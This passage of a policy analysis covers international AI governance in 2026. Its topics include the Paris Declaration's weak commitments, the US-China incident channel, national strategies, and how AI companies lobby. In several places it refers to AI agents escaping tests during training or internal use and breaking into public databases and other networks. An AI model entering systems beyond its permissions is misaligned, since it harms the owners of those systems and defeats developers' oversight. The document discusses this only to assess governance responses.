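All four wanted better reporting of incidents, and no proposal in Xinhua's summary included a limit on training or a penalty. A critic who follows Bachrach and Baratz would attribute much of this to the guest list, because people who run AI companies are unlikely to recommend penalties for them.

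A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, similarly criticizes the Council for hearing from the executives who call for a pause while racing to build more powerful systems. Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry, no woman spoke, and apart from member states' representatives nobody spoke for the Global South or civil society. The Council could have corrected some of this by inviting Maria Ressa, the Nobel peace laureate from the Philippines who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio. She also objects that the speakers ignored lost jobs and inequality, and says the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal.

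Her complaint about the subjects is weaker than her complaint about the speakers. The Security Council deals with peace and security, and she acknowledges that many members warned it not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. A meeting about all of AI's possible effects on society would probably have produced even less. But the choice of speakers mattered whatever the subject. A minister whose country's public databases had been entered by an agent could have publicly asked Altman why OpenAI took so long to report it.

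### The text of the Paris Declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI executives had held at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign.

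The signatory lists differ here too. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the original six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Canadian prime minister's office also named four non-profit and research groups, including Bengio's LawZero, and said it would keep updating the list, according to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (NTV, 2026).

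The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly among the developers of the most advanced models. Google and Meta did not sign, and the list contains no Chinese developer.

The Declaration is weak on obligation, the first of the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use to grade commitments. Global News calls it non-binding, and the Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement. Some of its promises are firmer than others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, but they only "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip out a model's safeguards. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, but only "recognize the need" to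 clarify who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses a border. The provision on cross-border damage is probably the more important of the two for Australians affected by an American developer's agent.

Developers also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already refuses access to outsiders could argue that this is its existing practice.

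The text is also imprecise. It sets no capability threshold or deadline and does not define a serious incident. Its most specific part is the promise to build shutdown mechanisms, which covers training and internal use, the stages at which the 2026 break-ins took place. However, the promise does not specify when developers must use these mechanisms, and having one would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach until somebody decided to use it. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

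On delegation, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. This improves on the White House accord, under which a company's own board receives the reports. But the promise is only as strong as the national standards. A developer that sells in Europe already has to obey the European Union's rules, while in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the federal review of frontier models is voluntary. At the international level, the signatories delegate no authority and agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be."

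The Declaration would therefore score low on all three dimensions by the standards used for the earlier commitments, though it would get a little credit for naming public authorities. The French communiqué also contained neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, 2026).

### Companies and governments in one list of signatories

The French presidency claimed that the Declaration was the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Companies had already made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but in a separate text from the one governments signed. In Paris, governments and companies signed the same text. Macron had used this format before, when he launched the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity, which both states and companies supported. The United States did not join the Call until 2021, after a change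 of president.

A government that signs a joint text with a foreign developer can get a promise from it directly. Canada and Norway cannot regulate by law how OpenAI trains its models in California, and the government that could has declined to sign. A joint text at least gives Mark Carney and Støre a specific commitment to hold Altman to. It might also change what a developer wants from its own government, because a company that bears the cost of outside evaluation has a reason to want Google and Meta to bear it too, much as DuPont came to prefer a treaty that also covered its European competitors.

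The drawback concerns accountability, which Bovens defines as a relationship in which an actor answers to a forum. In the Declaration, the same "we" covers both the companies and the governments that should be judging them, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI has kept its word. In return, governments endorsed a "predictable regulatory framework" and linked the rules on liability to legal certainty for AI companies. Those are reasonable aims for a regulator, but a company that helps to define predictability may define it as few changes to the rules.

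A public promise can sometimes gain legal force in other ways. Consumer protection agencies may treat a broken promise as deception, and a government can write the promise into its purchasing contracts. The Declaration requires neither, so its effect depends largely on whether the nine governments follow it with their own laws.

### What leaders without frontier developers can achieve

Finland and Norway achieved more than publicity with the Call. France, Britain and Japan were missing from it in September but signed the Declaration only seven weeks later, in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic joined the governments. The Declaration also mentions the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

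However, the demands weakened as the supporters changed. Mandatory testing before deployment became support for evaluation where appropriate, and an institution that could set standards and enable verification became a possible mechanism for sharing information about incidents. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were not among the nine that signed in Paris. Bachrach and Baratz looked for this kind of disappearance, but it is unclear from the texts who removed what. The companies or the new governments may have resisted the stronger demands. Libnanews reports that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

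Some of these leaders are also ambivalent about taking the lead on international regulation. Karadeglija reports that when reporters asked Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, whether Canada was taking a leading role, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI. Carney had been discussing a "technology stability" board with other leaders. His government also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed in Paris. A middle power that hopes to build its own AI industry has some of the same reasons for caution as a host state.

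These leaders have practical means of influence. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call as president of the European Commission, which can already fine a frontier developer. Britain's AI Security Institute and its Japanese counterpart can supply expertise in evaluating models. Leaders can use this authority and expertise to build the parts of an agreement that do not need a host state's signature, such as common tests, a shared form for reporting incidents and a public collection of results. This work could make a treaty easier to write later, but it cannot make Washington or Beijing limit a training run. The leaders have drawn attention to that central question but have not yet secured a decision on it.

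### Do soft declarations lead to hard rules?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in Global News that without regulators to follow up the Paris Declaration, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." He does not object to its contents. The French AI safety group CeSIA also complained that the Declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

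Defenders of soft agreements reply that they prepare the way for hard ones, as the vague Vienna Convention on ozone did for the Montreal Protocol. AI offers one modest example. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California has since made this a legal duty for large frontier developers, though it might have done so without the Seoul promise.

The summits are worse evidence for the reply, because repeated declarations evidently do not become firmer just because time passes. Both host states signed at Bletchley in 2023, but three years later neither signed the Call or the Declaration, although the incidents had become more serious.

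In IPS Journal, the former OECD official recalls that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) against money laundering in 1989. The FATF is the better precedent for AI because its recommendations are not a treaty, yet governments take them seriously. It assesses each country and publishes a list of those that fall short, and banks treat listed countries with suspicion. A non-binding standard can therefore carry a real penalty if somebody checks compliance and names the offenders. However, the largest Western economies wanted both bodies, while the strongest AI power does not want a similar one for AI.

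She also suggests borrowing a rule from the OECD's convention against bribery. Its members approve an assessment of a country by consensus minus one, so the country being assessed cannot block the report. For published assessments, this rule would remove the veto that MIRI's draft treaty gives each host state, though neither government would readily agree to it. The convention also accepts different national laws as long as they have equivalent effects, which might answer Takaichi's concern. Choosing each country's representative would be harder. Banking supervisors on the Basel Committee have roughly the same job everywhere, but only a few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish a company.

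The Paris Declaration has no secretariat, budget or review date, and these administrative details will probably determine whether it prepares anything similar. Martin-Bariteau's objection will weaken if the signatories agree on a common form for incidents and publish the first evaluations in 2027, but it will prove correct if they issue another declaration instead.

### When the leader who raised the subject leaves office

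Rishi Sunak convened the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and lost office eight months later. The next British government declined to sign a declaration in Paris in 2025, and its successor under Andy Burnham signed there in 2026. The institute Sunak founded survived both changes of prime minister, although the government renamed it. It had staff and a budget, so a new prime minister would have had to decide to close it, whereas a declaration can lapse without a decision.

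The same difference matters at the UN, where Guterres steps down at the end of 2026 after ten years. In September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), and he endorsed the Call on the day it launched. The scientific panel does not depend on him because the General Assembly created it. The fund and the pledges he announced in Geneva are more vulnerable to his departure, and Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so the host states have a say over who will set much of the UN's agenda.

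Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and the French constitution bars him from a third in a row. He has supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit in Japan, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*. A summit there would give the subject another sponsor.

Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of discussions during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reports, and has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. He wants to advance international standards while encouraging uses such as cancer and dementia treatment. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and is due to hold its own summit in December, too late to have shaped the Call or the Declaration.

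The G20 has a clear advantage over the Paris group because the United States, China and India all belong to it. As chair, Britain can put frontier AI on the programme and circulate a first draft, perhaps including the common definition of an incident that Bengio asked for. But the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to accept any text on frontier models.

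## How national strategies differ and what that blocks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents but not to limit what their developers may build. It is tempting to put this down to rivalry, but governments can differ in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy:

- Interest: a government whose developers are ahead has more to lose from a limit than one whose developers are behind.
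- Belief: governments disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.
- Legal form: some governments pass statutes, while others rely on pledges or administrative orders.
- Trust: a government may doubt that a rival will keep its promises, or that its own secrets would be safe with inspectors.

Differences in legal form are the easiest to reconcile, because a treaty can specify a result and let each state reach it through its own law. Evidence can narrow differences in belief, and verification can partly make up for a lack of trust. Conflicting interests between states are harder to resolve, because they can remain even if inspectors catch every breach.

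### The United States

The United States leads in AI and wants to keep its lead. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that winning the AI race means having the best technology, making American systems the global default and securing the supply chains. A limit on capability would interfere with the first of these aims, but a promise to report accidents would not affect any of them.

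Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the technology is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful management. He then said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But in a Fox News report from the same day, cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant national rules, or he may have been improvising.

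Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, is more consistent. He rejected centralised international control of AI at the Security Council in September, according to a defence adviser writing in The Indian Express (*AI global governance needs China to sign on*). After that month's summit with Xi, he wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios objects to who would make the rules, so stronger evidence of danger might not change his mind. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is a setback for Burnham's plans there.

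This is one administration's position. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

The US administration is willing to coerce the AI industry, but mainly over who gets the technology. Under the White House accord, safety measures are legally voluntary and companies police themselves, while a company that sells a restricted chip to a Chinese customer can face prosecution.

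This strategy relies mainly on export controls. The government requires licences for advanced chips, which limits the computing power that Chinese developers can buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced chip they can get with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Some Chinese companies got around the limit by renting better chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts this remote access. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the rule closes a loophole worth billions of dollars in chips.

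The controls help preserve the American lead, but they also affect what the United States can offer China in a negotiation. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but he says it has ordered few H200s because it is building its own. If that is why, offering more H200s would gain the United States very little. The rentals suggest that Chinese companies still want the best chips, but offering those would give away part of the lead that the controls protect.

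Chinese commentators argue that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the low H200 orders are consistent with their argument. Self-sufficiency would make it harder to keep a chip registry complete.

Trust between the US and China is also low. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios, in a White House memo, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. A government that believes this will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

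### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States does cooperate with other governments on AI through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to the members' economic security. By June 2026 the group included the European Union, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Britain, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Finland and Norway, which wrote the Call for Control, were also members.

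On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor an advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy and computer networks that AI supply chains depend on.

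Most of the dangers in the text come from outsiders who steal, disrupt or take control. It mentions misuse of the technology but not the possibility that a developer loses control of its own agents. The signatories plan five working groups, and the one on security and resilience could take up that problem. Another, on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", is unlikely to propose limits on training.

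Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the agreement a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). So the United States does seek international commitments on AI when they protect its own developers, though it refuses those that would restrain them.

China saw the declaration as excluding other countries. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

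### China

China has less computing power than the United States and wants time to catch up and foreign users for its models. It gets many of those users through open-weight models, which already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Releasing open weights suits a country short of advanced chips because foreign users run the models on their own hardware, but it also weakens any future limit on AI.

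Xi presents this as fairness. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body, based in the city, that promotes cooperation and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". On paper it goes further than the Call for Control, but its stated aims do not include inspections or any limit on developers. For now it is better understood as an offer to countries that want access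 to AI and have little influence in Washington.

At home, China regulates AI through binding administrative rules. Companies must register algorithms and label synthetic content, and the 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. The 2023 rules are strict about what reaches the public, but they exempt unreleased research and development. The 2026 break-ins happened during this kind of internal work, so an agent that escaped from a Chinese developer might raise the same legal question that OpenAI's agent raised in Europe.

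The Chinese leadership's view of the risk is less clear. Xi often says that AI must remain under human control, which is compatible with moving fast. The claim that China refuses to slow down rests mainly on Trump's word. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added "That is China's position also", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's remarks at the White House that week were about human control, not speed. Still, China's conduct supports Trump's claim, since a government willing to slow down would probably have tried to get something in return.

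The distrust is mutual. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. The rule of 16 November probably confirmed their suspicion.

### Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf

The European Union has chosen binding law. It can be strict because most of the developers its rules restrain are foreign, so much of the burden falls on other countries. Ursula von der Leyen's signature on the Call suggests that the Commission takes the risk seriously. But Europe relies on American chips and models, and it learned in June how quickly an American order can cut off its access. That may be why the Commission was preparing to join a supply-chain pact with Washington while its AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

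Britain has expertise in frontier AI but little law to govern it. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has delayed the bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models largely because developers let it, and a strict law could put both that access and American goodwill at risk. Britain signed the Paris Declaration on safety on 9 November and the San Francisco Declaration six days later. Japan also signed both. The two texts do not conflict, but only the San Francisco Declaration has the backing of a host state.

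India hosted the AI summit in February but did not sign the Call in September. The defence adviser in The Indian Express thinks India should join any open framework, but accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models. This advice is not official policy, but it suggests a plausible motive. A country that hopes to have frontier developers may fear that limits adopted now would make the present ranking permanent. That can't be the whole explanation, because other governments with similar hopes signed.

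The UAE signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration. According to The National, it also belongs to a group of countries supporting the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on safe AI, and Abu Dhabi has recently made agreements with OpenAI. Qatar signed in San Francisco, and Bahrain signed in Paris. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but need American chips, so they have good reason to stay on friendly terms with everyone. Joining several camps is easy as long as none of the texts is binding. If verification ever begins, these governments will matter more than their size suggests, because inspectors would need to see what runs in their data centres.

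### The US–China talks in 2026

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) said in a commentary soon afterwards that the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In September the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the negotiations. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

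Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agree on these points. The White House said both leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence".

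The fact sheet did not define an incident. It was also unclear what notice each side would owe the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an agent escaped from an American developer's test and entered the network of a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. An American official could use the channel to explain that it was an accident.

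For that to work, the American official has to know about the escape. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The United States has only part of such a reporting system, in state laws such as California's.

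The Chinese government also has to believe the explanation, but a real attacker would claim an accident too. The agent's logs would be the most convincing proof, but they might reveal how the developer's model works or where the Chinese network is weak. Triolo likewise thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Experts also disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo would expect one whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's narrower test, an intrusion like the one in Australia would not trigger a warning. A low threshold would produce many warnings, some of them embarrassing, but it would give officials practice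 before a crisis.

By mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials largely communicated directly, according to VOA. Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The San Francisco Declaration followed, and the new chip rule came a day later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

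The leaders met in Shenzhen anyway, on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no limit on training and no definition of an incident.

A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement. Xi's public remarks about human control are consistent with it but do not mention the armed forces.

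Bessent also described the agreement in different ways. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision, but a rule about launching major operations might allow it, because a person could start the operation and leave the rest to machines. The word "involved" is also vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, in which case a human would be involved but would decide very little.

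A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Bessent's version would cover much more. But on the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). So they could put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to. Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed on the idea in conversation, and nobody has negotiated the wording.

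The AI talks are part of the trade talks and depend on them. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, the officials meant to set up the incident channel will be busy with tariffs. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is a poor basis for a system that has to work under their successors.

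### Where agreement exists and where it stops

| Issue | United States | China | Other powers | Where agreement stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Agreed to a channel with China | Agreed to the same channel | EU law requires developers to report, and the UAE and the Commission backed shared reports in the Call | No common definition of an incident, and no working channel by mid-November |
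| Biological weapons | Bound by the existing ban | Bound by the existing ban | Britain, India and the UAE are bound too | No specific rule on AI, and no inspectorate |
| Human control of military use | Bessent reports an agreement | Xi supports human control of AI in general | Not part of the reported agreement | Nothing in writing, and unclear scope |
| Pre-release testing | Voluntary federal review | Security assessments for some public services | Binding duties in the EU, voluntary testing in Britain | Talk of sharing methods, but no common standard or power to stop a release |
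| Limits on capability | Opposed to international control | No public offer of a limit | The Call suggests thresholds for convening states, not a ceiling | No agreement |

Biological weapons are probably the best candidate for quick progress. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists help with building them among the risks that concern both countries, and neither government gains if a terrorist group gets such help from a chatbot. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the existing ban with an AI verification system. That pledge is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's dislike of global governance, and it may give American negotiators some room to negotiate. But a promise to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model achieves little if users can retrain their own copy, so China would have to restrict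 the open-weight releases that attract users abroad.

Engineers from both countries could compare methods for detecting deception or hacking skills in AI models without revealing much about their own. But a shared test restrains anyone only if someone must act on a bad result, and no US statute gives the government the power to require that.

In the table, the United States and China generally come closest to agreement on measures that leave the American lead alone, and do not agree on measures that would change it. Differences in legal form explain little of this, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel even though China has binding rules and the United States prefers pledges.

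### Whether rivalry rules out agreement

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

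Rivalry does not rule out all agreement, and a common argument is that rivals sign arms control agreements when these serve both. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers met in the week of the Shenzhen summit to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The two militaries had also held crisis talks in Washington earlier that month. But rules for encounters at sea reduce accidents without limiting how many ships either navy builds, so they are a precedent for an AI incident channel but not for a ceiling on training.

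International rules for cyberspace are a less encouraging comparison. The Indian Express recounts that a UN group of experts, including some from rival states, first convened in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms. Its successor then deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. Governments reaffirmed the norms in 2021, but they are still not binding.

The reply depends mostly on the condition "when it serves both", which a capability limit may not meet. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers and both advance at the same speed. The two governments agree on a ceiling that the Americans will reach in four months. The Americans stop there, and the Chinese reach it eight months later. The United States has then lost its entire lead, although neither side cheated. If both sides instead stopped at once, the eight-month lead would become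 permanent, and China would have the stronger reason to refuse, much as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan.

A change of belief might solve this problem, but better inspections would not. If both governments thought that any system above the ceiling would probably escape control, a lead above it would be worthless to them, and the Americans would lose little by letting China catch up below it. The conflict of interest therefore depends partly on what each side believes about the risk, so Trump's remark that the technology is "almost completely good" is a bigger obstacle than his dislike of "globalist" rules.

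Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, but it also makes a ceiling look like a gift to China. A narrower lead might make Trump more willing to give it up in a deal, as the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 once the Soviet Union had largely caught up. It might equally persuade him to race harder.

The American objection to global governance does not rule out a treaty between two governments. Kratsios rejects an international authority, but such a treaty would not need one, because each government would use its own inspectors and intelligence to check the other's compliance. This would fit the American position better than anything Finland and Norway have proposed, though it would give other countries no say.

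## Industry lobbying and its effect on the rules

People usually attribute Washington's resistance to limits on frontier AI to rivalry with China and to the industry's influence. Companies are certainly trying to shape the rules, but it is harder to tell how often they succeed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, says all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). He overstates this, since a network that wants stricter rules says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections.

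### Lobbying, expertise and capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a public decision by contacting the people who make it. Some of it is useful, because an official who has never trained a model needs somebody to explain what a safety test can detect, and many of the people who know work for developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting problem that officials seek expertise from dominant companies with a stake in the answer.

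Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the word "capture" for something narrower than influence. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when it intentionally and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that merely happens to suit an industry doesn't qualify. Anyone who alleges capture should pass three tests:

1. Describe the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could refute.
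2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

Famous evidence of regulatory capture often fails to prove it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

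They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. The distinction matters because people who find any capture tend to recommend deregulation, which helps the industry they accuse of it.

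### How companies influence policy

Companies have at least five ways to influence AI policy:

- Campaign money: executives and companies can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that advertise for or against candidates without coordinating with them. The money can elect an ally or frighten other legislators.
- Direct lobbying: company staff and hired firms meet legislators and officials, object to drafts and suggest wording.
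- Information: a developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does, and can choose what to disclose.
- Hiring officials: a former official brings contacts and knowledge of the process, and a serving official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer.
- Withholding products: a company warns that it will leave a market if the rules are too strict. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe over the AI Act, then took it back within days.

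For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts which channels of industry influence mattered most. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and researchers at think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly American. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time.

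Agenda-setting came up as an important means of industry influence in 15 of the 17 expert interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academics came up in ten, control of information in nine, and the media and the social or intellectual status of industry figures in seven each. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts. The experts' examples of agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, and presenting a company's own safety policy as the natural model for a law.

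A former congressional staffer described another tactic, in which companies move an argument into technical details. The staffer compared it to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The company knows the numbers better, and groups with a legitimate interest in the political question can no longer follow the discussion.

In one example of the revolving door between government and industry, Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft is also one of the largest companies in AI and might have had two seats anyway.

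The ranking counts how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much effect it had. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of channels before the interviews, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence.

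### When business loses

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. Few voters keep track of the rules on company takeovers, so politicians defer to managers who claim to understand those rules. Culpepper calls this quiet politics.

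Public attention reduces the political influence of business but does not eliminate it. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) recounts that Swiss business was united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay and lost both. It was also united against an inheritance tax, and won after persuading the press that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms.

Other research also finds that business often loses. Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a top spender on lobbying, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. In a 2015 study of European Union legislation, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall found that business was less successful than citizen groups, partly because it was often defending existing rules when both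 the Commission and the Parliament wanted change.

These studies cover issues that were openly contested. Business may do better on issues that nobody else notices, which are harder to count. For frontier AI, Culpepper's theory implies that the industry will struggle to win a public fight over whether to regulate, but may do well on the definition of an incident or the choice of auditor.

### What the lobbying totals measure

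Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Their third-quarter filings showed $2.11 million and $1.53 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent more by the end of June than in all of 2025.

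Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

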